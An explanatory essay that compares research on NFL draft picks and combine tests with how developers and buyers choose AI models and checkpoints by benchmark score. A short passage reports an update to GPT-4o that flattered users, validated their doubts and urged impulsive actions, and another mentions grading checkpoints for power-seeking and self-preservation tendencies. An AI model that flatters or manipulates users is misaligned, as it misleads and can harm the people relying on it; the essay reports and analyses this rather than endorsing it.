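# What sports draft research teaches about choosing AI models and checkpoints by benchmark score

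## What do a sports draft and the choice of an AI checkpoint have in common?

A sports draft is a yearly event in which the teams of a league take turns choosing new players, usually with the worst team first. Nobody can know how well a young player will do as a professional, so the teams rely on test results, college records and scouts' opinions. Economists and statisticians have studied how these choices turned out years later. People who build or buy artificial intelligence (AI) now make a similar choice when they use test scores to pick from many models, or from many versions of one model.

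The best-known result of draft research, that early picks disappoint, is easy to misstate. The players teams choose first are, on average, the best in their draft. They disappoint relative to what teams pay for them and to what forecasters expected of them, and the difference between these two disappointments matters a good deal in both football and AI.

### The draft and what comes before it

The National Football League (NFL) is the top professional league in American football. The league gives each of its 32 teams one pick in each of the draft's seven rounds. Teams pick in reverse order of the previous season's results, from the team with the worst record to the winner of the Super Bowl, the championship game. The league can add up to 32 picks to compensate teams that lost players whose contracts had run out, for a maximum of 256.

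A team may use a pick or trade it. In 2013 the Miami Dolphins gave the Oakland Raiders the 12th and 42nd picks for the 3rd, a trade that *The Loser's Curse and the Critical Role of the Utility Function* (Brill and Wyner, 2025) discusses several times. Trades like this one leave a record of how much a team will give up to choose sooner.

The NFL's salary cap limits what each team may pay its players in a year, to $301.2 million for 2026. A new player's draft position largely fixes his pay under his first contract, and, as Brill and Wyner explain, that pay is often far below what his play is worth. A team that drafts well therefore has room left under the cap to hire experienced players.

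Long before draft day each year, NFL staff look into the backgrounds of about 3,000 college players to confirm who may enter, and scouts go to games and study film. In late winter, the NFL invites a few hundred of the leading prospects (319 in 2026) to the combine, where teams measure them and test them in standard drills. The drills include a 40-yard dash, a bench press, two kinds of jump and several short runs with sharp changes of direction. Players at earlier combines also took the Wonderlic, a test of cognitive ability that an older NFL guide describes as 50 questions in 12 minutes.

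By the NFL's account, the combine grew out of medical examinations. In the 1970s, prospects had begun traveling from city to city for a separate physical with each interested team. The first joint camp, in 1982, brought 163 prospects to Tampa so that 16 teams could share the results. Teams still give medical checks and interviews more weight than the televised drills. Jeff Foster, who runs the event, has said that most evaluators use it to validate what they have already seen on film. Teams also visit prospects at their colleges and hold private workouts. By draft day, a team has many different kinds of evidence and has to use them to produce a single ranked list of names.

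### Runs, checkpoints and scores

Today's AI models are very large sets of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts little by little as it works through data. A training run is one complete process of adjustment, with a given set of data, settings and random choices. During the run, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model that differs somewhat from the ones before and after it.

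Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes an earlier form of the practice, in which customers ran the same benchmark program on several computers to decide which one to buy. A leaderboard publicly ranks models by benchmark score or by users' votes.

A safety evaluation tests how often a model behaves harmfully or deceptively, or whether it can do dangerous things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 covers safeguards against misuse, user wellbeing and honesty, among other topics. The results often take the same form as benchmark scores. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) gave 16 checkpoints of one model the same 76 tasks and had a second AI model grade every answer from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental convergence, the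 tendency to seek things such as power or self-preservation as a means to other ends. Because only the checkpoint varied, a developer could use these scores to rank the checkpoints by safety, just as benchmark scores can rank them by skill.

### Who chooses by score

A buyer chooses among finished models. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest for AI in solving linguistic puzzles, also tested strong models outside its computing limits, giving priority to those ranked high on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index and to a spread of providers. That is a sensible way to draw up a shortlist, but a commentary in Fortune (2025) warned companies against buying on leaderboard position alone. Some buyers can run their own trials, as customers with early access to Claude Fable 5 did before Anthropic launched it in June 2026. Scores may not separate the leading candidates. Two top models came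 out in the same week of February 2026 with tiny differences in their headline results, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, says that only using them showed how they differed.

Lambert tells his students that every training decision, including which checkpoint a developer ships, rests on benchmark numbers. The robotics study *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) began with 181 candidate checkpoints. Trying each one in 100 scenarios on each of four tasks would have taken 72,400 trials. The researchers instead screened the candidates on a narrower set of tests, ran six finalists through all four tasks, and chose the winner from those, using 7,980 trials in total. The draft process similarly narrows 3,000 college players to 319 at the combine, because in both cases examining every candidate closely takes a lot of work.

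Some developers also keep a held-out test, a set of tasks they use only to score the candidate after choosing it. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) compared a starting model and five later checkpoints on 150 development tasks. It selected the checkpoint that led on all five measures, and only then scored it on 945 other tasks.

Teams do not always choose the top-scoring candidate. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, had already selected a late checkpoint of their model, Soofi S, when they tried 22 merged versions, each an average of the weights of several checkpoints. They ranked the candidates on four measures. The best merge had an average rank of 3.00, against 9.25 for the selected checkpoint, but they kept the checkpoint. The merge scored slightly higher in German (80.34% accuracy against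 80.10%) and slightly lower in English (77.28% against 77.39%), and the team did not consider such differences decisive. NVIDIA's developers did choose a merge as the final base version of a different model, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

The third kind of choice is a laboratory's decision about which training run to continue or which recipe to use for a full run. Droste and colleagues trained twelve small models that differed only in the German and other non-English part of their data, each on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The recipe with the best average rank on four scores, 1.75 against 3.25 for the runner-up, became the basis for the large model, Soofi S, whose full run took about 27 trillion tokens and 253,000 chip-hours. Testing the runner-up at that scale would have roughly doubled the computation, which is why laboratories choose recipes using small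 runs. The team used the small runs to pick a family of data, not to predict how good the large model would be.

Such decisions can also come in quick succession. In one sequence in *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), a 25:75 blend of two trained models solved 12 of 50 validation tasks and was kept. An average of three checkpoints solved 10 and was discarded. A 30:70 blend of the same two models used in the first blend solved only 5 and was also discarded. Either the blend is very sensitive to its proportions or a score out of 50 is only a rough guide, and the two blends' scores aren't enough to tell which.

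### The common structure

In each case, someone chooses among many candidates and cares about a target, such as a good career or good conduct in use, that nobody can observe until after the choice. The chooser therefore measures a proxy, something available now that should correlate with the target, and picks a candidate that scores best or close to best on it.

| Who chooses | Candidates | Proxy | Target |
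|---|---|---|---|
| NFL team | College players | Drills, college record, scouts' grades | A good professional career |
| Buyer | Finished models | Leaderboard position, published scores | Good work on the buyer's own tasks |
| Developer | Checkpoints | Benchmarks and safety evaluations | Useful and safe conduct in use |
| Laboratory | Small or unfinished runs | Early scores | Quality of the finished model |

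In *Compass and certificate*, the Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo observes that a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready for use. In Koyejo's view, critics and defenders of benchmarks often misunderstand each other because they have different uses of the same number in mind. Choosing a checkpoint involves both uses. During development, a score only has to point in roughly the right direction, but at release somebody treats it as a reason to make the model public.

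OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a proxy failed to predict the behaviour of an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI treats its pre-launch evaluations as a proxy for usefulness, and they generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on these results and launched the update. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the launch. None of the tests that decided the launch had measured sycophancy, so high scores on them were no evidence that the model would avoid it.

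In December 2021, The Next Web's *What AI researchers can learn from the NFL Combine* compared the combine to a benchmark and a team's private workouts to the checks a careful buyer runs itself. It proposed that benchmarking should be only the first round of scrutiny. Researchers do not appear to have taken up the comparison since. According to the article, the combine began as a remedy for "busts", players who do worse than predicted, which fits poorly with the league's own history of shared medical examinations. The article also gives no data on whether the drills predict anything, so the analogy is only a suggestion.

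### Three meanings of "underperformed"

A bust, in The Next Web's sense, is a pick that fell short of its forecast. Showing that this happens regularly requires forecasts from before the choice and results from after it, on the same scale. Whatever people choose for its high estimate tends to turn out worse than that estimate. This tendency, known as the winner's curse, can produce a bust even when the choice was the best one available. A checkpoint that scores 80% in selection and 74% afterward has disappointed its developer, but the developer still chose well if every other checkpoint would have scored 70%.

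A top pick can also be worth less than its price. A player's surplus value is what his performance is worth to the team minus what he costs. Suppose one player's performance is worth $12 million a year and he costs $10 million, while another's is worth $8 million and he costs $3 million. The first is the better player, but his surplus is only $2 million, compared with $5 million for the second. Measuring surplus requires putting performance and cost into the same units, which is difficult in football and open to dispute. Brill and Wyner accept that the earliest picks yield less surplus on average than picks later in the first round, but reject the inference that teams choose irrationally. In AI, the difference between performance and surplus matters to a buyer who pays by use and to a laboratory deciding where to spend its computing budget. It matters little when choosing between neighbouring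 checkpoints of one run, which cost about the same to make and operate.

The chooser would have done better with the same pick only if the next candidate turns out better than the top one. Football teams can usually find out, because another team takes the player they passed over and he has a career of his own. Brill and Wyner confirm that expected performance falls steadily from the first pick to the last, although there are exceptions such as Tom Brady, a sixth-round pick who won seven Super Bowls. A rejected checkpoint, however, usually stays in storage. Its developer can test it again but will seldom learn how it would have behaved with real users.

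One robotics team did test the checkpoints just before and after the one it selected. In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026), the researchers repaired a compressed robot-control model by further training and selected the checkpoint with the top score, 24 successes in 36 trials. On 36 held-out trials, that checkpoint succeeded 18 times, the one before it 20 times and the one after it 21 times. The researchers suggest that, besides luck, the selected checkpoint's score fell by six because the selection trials repeated the scenes from which they had drawn the training data. These results can't show that the team picked the wrong checkpoint, because at a success rate near one half, chance alone typically shifts a count out of 36 by about three, and the neighbouring checkpoints led by only two and three.

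## Are the top draft picks worth what teams pay for them?

A team that uses an early pick pays the player more than a later pick would earn, and it gives up the picks it could have received in a trade. Massey and Thaler (2013), in *The Loser's Curse*, weighed both against how the players went on to perform and concluded that teams greatly overvalue the earliest picks. A first version of the paper appeared in 2005 as *Overconfidence vs. Market Efficiency in the National Football League*. The later title refers to the worst team, which gets the first pick and, in their view, benefits from it only by trading it away.

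Their test compares the trade value of picks with the players' surplus value, which is performance minus cost. Suppose a team trades the 4th pick for the 12th and the 31st. If teams value picks correctly, the player taken 4th should bring as much surplus, on average, as the other two combined. The authors expected trade value to fall faster than surplus from the first pick onward.

### The price of a pick

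Teams made 1,078 trades involving draft picks between 1983 and 2008. Massey and Thaler set aside 663 that also included players, because they couldn't separate the value of the picks from the value of the players, and 7 with faulty records. Another 94 involved picks in future drafts. Their main estimate uses 313 trades of picks within a single draft, leaving out one trade that alone shifted the result a great deal. In the most common kind of trade, one team gave a single pick for two lower ones.

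The method assumes that the two sides of every trade were worth the same. The first pick has a value of 1, and a smooth curve gives the value of every other pick:

value of pick *t* = exp(−λ(*t* − 1)^β)

Here λ sets how fast the value falls, and β sets how that rate changes as the draft goes on. The pair of numbers that came closest to balancing all the trades at once was λ = 0.146 and β = 0.698. For the 10th pick, *t* − 1 is 9. Raising 9 to the power 0.698 gives about 4.6, multiplying by 0.146 gives 0.68, and exp(−0.68) is 0.51. Teams therefore valued the 10th pick at about half the first when they traded. The table gives each pick's trade value as a share of the first pick's.

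| Pick | 1983–1992 | 1993–2000 | 2001–2008 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 62% | 63% | 75% | 68% |
| 10th | 44% | 45% | 59% | 51% |
| 16th | 32% | 33% | 46% | 38% |
| 32nd | 16% | 17% | 25% | 20% |
| 64th | 6% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The curve fits the trades almost perfectly, partly because teams were using a price list. Mike McCoy, an engineer who then owned part of the Dallas Cowboys, drew it up in 1991 from trades made between 1987 and 1990. He wanted to describe how teams had been trading and did not ask what the picks ought to be worth. Cowboys staff took the list with them when they moved to other clubs, and the league came to know it as the Chart. By 2008, trades differed from it by only half as much as in 1983, and teams traded about three times as often. The shared prices also protected the people making the deals from being cheated, McCoy told the two economists.

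The Chart has lasted. *Exploring the Evolution of the NFL Draft Pick Trade Market Over Time* (Nathanson, 2023) fitted the same kind of curve to 40 years of trades. The web version of the study, at Dartmouth, notes that analysts have published many rivals to the Chart, but that Bill Belichick, the longtime New England coach, thought everybody probably still used about the same one.

Teams also had a rule of thumb for borrowing from next year's draft. To get a third-round pick now, a team would give up a second-round pick a year later. Massey and Thaler calculate that this is an interest rate of 136% a year, which is hard to defend even if teams value picks within a single draft correctly.

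### What the players give in return

Comparing prices with results requires a dollar value for performance. Massey and Thaler estimated one from the pay of veterans, who by their sixth season have had a chance to sign with any team. They sorted every season of a player's career into one of five classes: out of the league, on a roster but starting no games, starting fewer than 14 of the 16 games, starting 14 or more, or elected to the Pro Bowl, the league's all-star game. They estimated how pay in the sixth to eighth seasons depended on a player's position and his previous five seasons, with recent seasons counting for more. On average, a record of never starting was worth about $0.9 million a year in 2008 dollars, occasional starting $1.9 million, regular starting $4.8 million and Pro Bowl play $8.2 million.

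They applied these values to players in their first five seasons after the draft. They valued a young regular starter at what a team would pay a veteran with the same position and record. His surplus was that value minus his actual cost under the salary cap. The averages include players who had dropped out of the league.

| Per player and season | Performance value | Pay | Mean surplus | Median surplus |
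|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | $4.10 million | $3.08 million | $1.02 million | $0.46 million |
| Second round | $2.53 million | $1.36 million | $1.17 million | $0.76 million |

First-round players' performance was worth about $1.56 million more per season than second-round players', but they cost $1.72 million more. Surplus, the value of a player's performance minus his cost, rose through the first round, peaked near the start of the second, and declined through the rest of the draft. The first pick therefore had the lowest surplus in its round, although teams priced it at about four times the first pick of the second round.

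Expected performance still fell steadily from the first pick onward. Half of all Pro Bowl seasons came from players taken in roughly the first 25 picks, while the median draft position for seasons spent out of the league was 169th. Teams can tell good prospects from bad ones, but they pay too much for early picks relative to later ones.

The calculation assumes that veterans' pay fairly measures what performance is worth. This is more plausible than teams' poor judgment of young players might suggest, partly because teams have much more information about veterans. Pay also correlates more strongly with performance among veterans (0.73) than among players in their first five years (0.55), when draft order largely determines pay. The five classes are also crude, and Duquette and Cebula argue that the original analysis used flawed data. They use player-standardized figures from Pro Football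 Reference instead. However, when Massey and Thaler repeated their analysis for wide receivers, using the yards each gained from catches, they again found that surplus rose through the first round. They caution that the surplus curve keeps its shape under many modelling choices, but the exact dollar values change.

### Two players for one

In a second test, which doesn't use dollar values, Massey and Thaler listed the pairs of later picks that a team could have received for each first-round pick in the 1991–2004 drafts. A pair qualified if its total value on the Chart was 90% to 100% of the original pick's, so the simulated trades slightly favoured the team moving up. For example, a team could have traded the first pick for the 14th and 15th. Massey and Thaler then counted what the players taken with these picks did over five seasons.

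Across 8,526 possible trades, the team moving down gained an average of 5.4 starts a season, and it gained starts in 74% of the trades. The number of Pro Bowl selections did not change reliably for 20 of the 32 first-round picks. It rose for 9 and fell for 3.

The 5.4 figure somewhat overstates the strategy's benefit, because two players will usually start more games than one, and a team can field only so many players. In a later manuscript, from September 2012, Massey and Thaler report a stricter comparison in which the team keeps only the better of the two players. The gain shrinks to 0.83 starts a season, with no change in Pro Bowl selections. This advantage is small, but the better player costs almost 50% less than the original pick, and the team also acquires the second player. The comparison still has a weakness, because the team has to employ both players to learn which is better.

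Their simplest analysis compared each player with the next one drafted at his position. The player drafted earlier went on to start more games 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Two such players were typically seven picks apart. At the top of the draft, that is the gap between the 1st pick and the 8th, which the price curve values at only 57% of the 1st. This result is the closest to a choice between two checkpoints with similar scores, because it leaves out prices and wages.

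The 52% is consistent with the steady decline in performance. A small edge between neighbouring picks adds up over two hundred picks, so the early players can be much better than the late ones even when each is hard to tell from the next. The 52% is also an average over all rounds, and the edge may be larger at the top, where teams spend most of the money.

A team that trades up for a player might know something about him that other teams do not. Massey and Thaler found no clear evidence of this when they compared 221 players for whom teams had traded up with 3,409 others, adjusting for draft position. They looked at whether players stayed in the league, how many games they played and started, and whether they were selected for the Pro Bowl. The estimates slightly favoured the players teams had traded up for, who were 2.7% more likely to be in the league, but chance could easily explain the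 differences.

Teams whose trades over four years had brought in more surplus, by the study's estimate, later won more games. In the last four years of the data, a one-standard-deviation improvement in trading went with about 1.5 extra wins in a 16-game season. Over the full period, however, including trading in the model raises the share of variation in winning records that it explains only from 9.3% to 10.1%. The researchers acknowledge that teams that trade well may win more because they are well run in other ways too.

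### Why teams might overpay

Massey and Thaler had predicted the overpricing from laboratory psychology, which finds that people's forecasts tend to be more extreme than their evidence justifies. A scout who sees a fast, strong college player should weigh that evidence against the record of earlier prospects. Over their first five years, first-round picks spent 15.3% of their seasons without a single start and only 12.8% as Pro Bowl players. To keep their forecasts close to such averages, scouts would have to admit that they can't reliably tell good players from great ones, which is what teams hire them to do.

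Overconfidence makes the overpricing worse, and in experiments it grows as people receive more information. Football teams study prospects for months, especially those they expect to be drafted early. If each extra report adds more confidence than accuracy, the most-studied players will be the most overpriced. A team may also overpay because it assumes its rivals admire a player as much as it does, and trades up to beat competition that doesn't exist, or because it fears it will regret passing over a future star.

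The price data can't separate these explanations, because they all predict the same steep curve. An unpublished analysis of scouts' forecasts, mentioned in the paper, bears more directly on the mechanism. Scouts predicted exceptional careers more often than such careers occurred, and among the players they rated as future superstars, the ratings were unrelated to later performance.

Such mistakes could survive in a competitive league because a clever team has few ways to profit from them. Traders who think a share is overpriced can bet against it and drive the price down, but a team can't bet against another team's first pick. The best-run teams also usually finish high in the standings, so they seldom have a top pick to trade for more than it is worth.

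### Paying for the chance of a star

Brill and Wyner repeated the analysis on the drafts of 2013 to 2023 and found the same pattern in surplus. They object to the word "overvalued" because it assumes that a team should want the highest average surplus. A team might reasonably prefer, for example, the best chance of getting a player so good that he transforms its prospects of winning a Super Bowl. They argue that the prices teams pay look rational if that is the aim.

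The argument is that a modest advantage in average ability can mean a much larger advantage in the chance of finding an elite player. In a hypothetical example, the abilities of early and later picks follow bell curves of the same width, but the early picks' average is half a standard deviation higher. About 69% of early picks would exceed the later picks' average, compared with 50% of later picks. But if "elite" means three standard deviations above the later picks' average, about 0.62% of early picks would qualify, compared with only 0.13% of later picks. An early pick would then be more than four times as likely to be elite as a later pick, so trading one early pick for two later ones would be a poor deal.

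Whether Miami did well in its 2013 trade with Oakland depends on which of the two goals is used to judge it. Miami gave up the 12th and 42nd picks for the 3rd. At the trade rates of 2001–2008, the 3rd pick was worth about 0.84 of a first pick and the other two together about 0.72, so Miami gave up a little less than the going rate. Judged by surplus, it still did badly. On Massey and Thaler's curve, which reflects the pay rules of their period, every other pick in the first two rounds brings more surplus than the first pick, but at most about 1.2 times as much. Miami therefore gave up at least 2 times the first pick's surplus and got back at most about 1.2 times.

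The result reverses when picks are judged by the chance of getting an elite player. On a scale where the first pick counts as 1, Brill and Wyner put the 3rd pick at 0.893 and the 12th and 42nd together at 0.639. These figures are relative values, not probabilities. A team that cared only about finding a star did well to make the trade.

Massey and Thaler had anticipated a similar reply. They doubted that one man could transform a football team, which has 53 players and 22 regular starters, and they pointed out that the two best quarterbacks of the day, Peyton Manning and Tom Brady, had been picked 1st and 199th. They also raised the assumed value of the very best players, about seven a season, by 50% and then by 100%, and surplus still rose through the first round. When they raised every player's value by 50%, surplus fell over the round, but only by about 20%, while price fell by about 75%.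 In the simulated trades, moving down did not reduce the number of Pro Bowl selections.

These checks answer the objection only for ordinary stars. Pro Bowl seasons made up 3% of all the seasons in the data, which is far too many for each to have transformed a team. Brill and Wyner have rarer players in mind. One threshold in their analysis is performance worth 19.7% of the salary cap. Under the 2009 cap of $128 million, that would have been about $25 million a year, three times the average value that the earlier study assigned to a Pro Bowl player, so even doubling that value would not have reached the threshold. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different periods and measure performance differently, but it suggests that the dispute is about a group of players too small to have much effect on counts of starts and Pro Bowls.

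One weakness of this reply is that almost any behaviour is rational under some goal, so finding a goal that fits the prices doesn't show that teams have that goal, or that they should. Showing that would take separate evidence of how much one extraordinary player raises a team's chance of a championship, and how much the team gives up elsewhere to get him. The hope of getting a star also doesn't explain the 52%, or the ordinary results of the players teams traded up to get. It can justify paying for an early pick, but it gives a team no reason to think it knows better than other teams which player will be the star.

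So the evidence doesn't prove that teams are irrational, but it does support the narrower finding that a team seeking the most performance for its money across its whole roster should be willing to trade down from its earliest picks on the usual terms.

### After the 2011 pay cut

In 2011, the league and its players signed a new labor agreement that cut the pay of the earliest picks. Cutting a player's pay doesn't change how well he plays, so each dollar cut adds a dollar to his surplus, and the agreement should have made the top picks a better bargain. In their 2012 manuscript, Massey and Thaler judged the change too small to matter much, since it fell mainly on the top three to five picks, and reported that the broad pattern remained. The later replication supports them, since it covers the drafts of 2013 to 2023, all held under the new rules.

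Cole (2026), in *The best defense of economics is a paper about the NFL*, takes the agreement as proof that the two economists were right. It is consistent with their work, but owners negotiated it with a union, and veterans had their own reason to favour lower pay for newcomers under a fixed cap. The agreement also did not address the main mistake the study identified, which was in what teams give each other for picks.

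A newer study measured performance with season grades from the rating firm Pro Football Focus. According to Ohio State News' *How NFL draft position overpromises player potential*, the psychologist Dennis Shaffer and a co-author gathered grades for the first four years of 2,544 players drafted from 2011 to 2020. Higher picks did not perform significantly better than lower picks in the same round, and teams that traded down got better performance than teams that traded up. According to The Brighter Side's *NFL teams may be overpaying to move up in the draft*, players from the bottom third of the first round did no better than those from the top third of the second. Shaffer says that draft position still matters but that the connection is weaker than people think, so the university's summary goes too far in describing "no correlation" between performance and the way the league values draft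 positions. Comparisons within a round or across the border between two rounds involve players whom teams rated almost equally, so we can't infer much from them about the difference between the first pick and the hundredth.

The debate is still open. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human Behavior and Analytics in the NFL Draft* (2026) announced an April talk by Massey titled "Has the Loser's Curse Been Broken?"

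### Do some teams draft better than others?

If picking players is a skill, some teams should be better at it and draft well year after year. In his slides for *Flipping Coins in the War Room*, Massey (2011) writes that "clearly there is skill involved," then asks whether teams differ in it. Among players drafted from 1997 to 2007, Indianapolis's picks had earned the most Pro Bowl seasons, and Detroit's and Cleveland's the fewest. Commentators called some of Indianapolis's choices genius and mocked Cleveland's. But with 32 teams and a great deal of chance, some will have long runs of good or bad drafts even if all of them are equally skilled.

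A better test is whether success in one period predicts success in the next. In *NFL Teams Still Can't Beat the Draft*, Paine compared each player's Approximate Value, a single-number measure of his contribution, over his first five seasons with the average for his draft slot. A team's results in one year did not correlate with its results in the next, either in the drafts of 2014 to 2023 or in an earlier decade he had analyzed. Kansas City drafted best in the recent period, helped by the quarterback Patrick Mahomes, but had been mediocre at best in the earlier one. Seattle drafted best in the earlier decade and was unremarkable afterward.

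Teams often replaced their staff over that long a period, which would weaken any connection between decades. But Paine notes that successful teams that kept their decision-makers also fell back toward the average. In his earlier analysis, most general managers had shown no ability to beat the draft, and those with slight ability had still recently lost their jobs over poor drafts.

A team makes only about seven picks a year, and one player like Patrick Mahomes can outweigh all the others, so this test could easily miss a small difference in skill. Its result does make large, lasting differences unlikely. Skill may also be hard to see because every team has it. If all 32 teams watch the same film and study the same medical reports, their judgments will be about equally good, and luck will decide which team comes out ahead in a given year.

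Paine calls the draft an efficient market, meaning that no team regularly picks players who do better than their slots. In *No Team Can Beat the NFL Draft*, Paine also finds a strong relationship between draft slot and performance. Massey and Thaler agree that the draft order is informative, but they argue that teams pay too much for the top picks. If so, a team could gain by trading down even if it can't judge players better than other teams do.

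### Other leagues

In *The Existence and Persistence of a Winner's Curse*, Burger and Walters studied baseball free agents, experienced players for whom several clubs may bid. The winning bidder tends to be a club that has overestimated the player, and Burger and Walters conclude that clubs do not fully correct for this. Free agents have professional records, so the problem persists even when clubs have better evidence than college statistics. In a draft, no rival can bid for a player once a team's turn has come, and any overpayment happens when a team trades for that turn.

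Research on professional basketball suggests that teams are slow to revise their opinions of players. Massey and Thaler give this as one possible reason why draft position still predicted a football player's pay more than five years after the draft, even when they controlled for his performance. If football coaches likewise give early picks extra chances to play, then judging players by games started overrates those picks, and the case for trading down is stronger than the simulated trades suggest.

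Paying heavily for a small chance of a superstar is easier to defend in basketball than in football, even if that player's expected surplus is low. A basketball team has only five players on the court, and the two economists accept that one of them can transform the team in a way that a single football player hardly can.

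## Do the tests used before a draft predict who will play well?

Players drafted early have better careers on average than those drafted later, so teams must know something about them beforehand. It is less clear how much of that knowledge comes from the tests, because teams also have many other kinds of evidence by draft day. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing players' test results with their professional performance.

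Most of these studies report correlations, which range from −1 to 1 and show how closely two measurements follow each other. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measurement that the other explains, which is 25% for a correlation of 0.5 but only 4% for a correlation of 0.2.

### Drills and careers

The weakest links between test results and later play come from the Australian Football League (AFL), which has its own draft and combine. Gogos, Larkin and colleagues (2020), in *Combine performance, draft position and playing position are poor predictors*, studied 1,488 players drafted between 1999 and 2016 whose careers had ended. They compared sprints, jumps, endurance runs and body measurements with how many matches each man played and with two ratings of his play. Together, the tests explained about 4% of the variation in matches played and about 3% of the variation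 in the ratings. No single test explained as much as 2% of the variation in matches played.

Draft order did better than the tests on only one of these outcomes, matches played. The correlation was −0.35 (negative because the best pick has the lowest number), which explains about 12% of the variation. Adding draft order to the test results raised the share of variation explained in the main rating only from 3% to 4%. Clubs' choices seem to have been much better at predicting how often a man would play than how well.

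American football's drills look more useful. In *NFL Career Success as Predicted by NFL Scouting Combine*, Szekely, Sinnott and colleagues (2023) studied 805 players from 2013 to 2017 who had complete results on six drills. They built statistical models on four-fifths of the players and tested them on the rest. For 83% of the players tested, the best model correctly predicted whether they would ever take part in an NFL play. How impressive that is depends on how many did, since always predicting "yes" would be right 75% of the time if 75% of them played. How many plays each player would take part in was harder to predict. The drills explained 17% of the variation, and the predictions typically missed by 900 plays or more. The researchers count this as a failure, although a correlation of about 0.4 from six short exercises isn't negligible. They also cite a 2016 study that found the vertical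 jump and the 40-yard dash were related to how well running backs and wide receivers performed in games.

García-Rubio, Carreras and colleagues (2020), in *Citius, Altius, Fortius; Is It Enough to Achieve Success in Basketball?*, compared the combine results of 723 drafted basketball players with their statistics in their first professional year. Most of the correlations were below 0.3. One of the few exceptions was that, unsurprisingly, tall players with longer arms blocked more shots. An earlier study they discuss combined the measurements into three groups, one for size, one for power and quickness, and one for upper-body strength. These groups predicted performance both in the first year and over three years. They may have done better than single tests because combining related measurements averages out some of the error in each.

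### Tests of quarterbacks' minds

For about 50 years, teams gave draft prospects the Wonderlic, a test of cognitive ability. According to The Conversation's *Can an intelligence test forecast which quarterback draft prospects will have NFL success*, the scores of quarterbacks, who direct a team's attack and throw its passes, drew the most interest because people believed the position needed more brainpower. The evidence for the test is mixed. *Predicting the national football league potential of college quarterbacks* (Craig and Winchester, 2021) reviews a 2018 study by Pitts and Evans that found a positive correlation between quarterbacks' Wonderlic scores and their NFL performance. *Head in the game* (Boone, Zambrotta and colleagues, 2025) cites several other studies that found little predictive value. The NFL dropped the test in 2022, along with every other psychological assessment at the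 combine.

Boone and colleagues studied a newer test, the Athletic Intelligence Quotient. Of the 46 quarterbacks who had taken it before entering the league, they analyzed the 42 who had played more than three games. Draft position alone explained 32% of the variation in passer rating, a standard measure of how effective a quarterback's passes are. Adding the test's reaction-time score raised this to 40%. It also raised the share explained from 44% to 56% for Approximate Value, the all-round measure Paine used to compare teams' drafts.

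This is encouraging, but the sample is small and the researchers had many chances to find a positive result. They tested four mental abilities against a range of outcomes and reported models that kept only the statistically significant abilities. On its own, reaction time had a correlation of 0.20 with passer rating, which chance could easily produce among 42 people. The company that gives the test supplied the data, and two of the researchers had helped write the paper describing the test's development. A study of a new group of quarterbacks, with reaction time named in advance as the predictor, would provide much stronger evidence.

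### Why a good test can look useless

Nearly all of this research follows players whom teams had already chosen, but the tests may be most useful for predicting who gets drafted. In an Australian study that Gogos and colleagues cite, clubs drafted 75% of the young players who beat certain marks in both a 20-metre sprint and an endurance run. García-Rubio and colleagues report that drafted basketball players were taller than undrafted ones, had longer wingspans, and did better in jumping, agility and sprinting. Once only tall, quick players remain, they differ little in height and speed, and other qualities decide who does best. This weakens the correlation between test results and later performance, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

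An invented example with ten players shows how large the drop can be. All ten take a test and then have professional careers. In both rows of the table, 10 is best.

| Player | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Career | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 9 |

Across all ten players, the correlation is 0.92, and a team that drafts the four highest scorers, G to J, gets the four players with the best careers. But among those four, the correlation is zero. A researcher who could study only drafted players would conclude that the test was worthless, and a team that dropped the test for that reason would lose an excellent way to tell J from A.

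The effect is also strong in large groups. Suppose test scores and career outcomes both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5 among all young players, and teams draft the 5% with the highest scores. Among the drafted players, the correlation falls to about 0.21, so the share of variation explained drops from 25% to about 4%, which is roughly the AFL result. The Australian figures could come from a poor test, or from a fairly good one that teams had already used to reject players who were too slow.

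Clubs also consider things other than test scores, which weakens this effect but adds another. A slow player gets drafted only if he has some other strength, so slow draftees tend to be better than fast ones at something else. That can hide the value of speed or even make it look harmful.

A low correlation among drafted players is still useful to know about, because it suggests that a team shouldn't use small differences in sprint times to rank players it already rates highly. Similarly, a leaderboard may separate strong AI models from weak ones but be little help in choosing among the top five.

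### The quarterback dispute

The best-known claim that teams can't predict performance is about quarterbacks. Berri and Simmons (2011) found in *Catching a draft* "only a weak correlation" between teams' evaluations on draft day and how quarterbacks later performed. Many factors that improved a quarterback's draft position were unrelated to how he played in the NFL.

Berri and Simmons judged quarterbacks by measures such as yards gained per pass, because one who plays more will accumulate more yards and touchdowns even if he is no better. Much of their analysis also left out seasons in which a quarterback had fewer than 100 plays. Some minimum is sensible, because a quarterback can get a high rating from only a few passes. Boulier, Stekler and colleagues (2009), in *Evaluating National Football League Draft Choices*, found six quarterbacks with a higher career passer rating than Peyton Manning,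 but only one of them had thrown more than 30 passes. By Berri and Simmons's measures, quarterbacks picked 11th to 50th and those picked 51st to 90th both outperformed those picked in the top ten.

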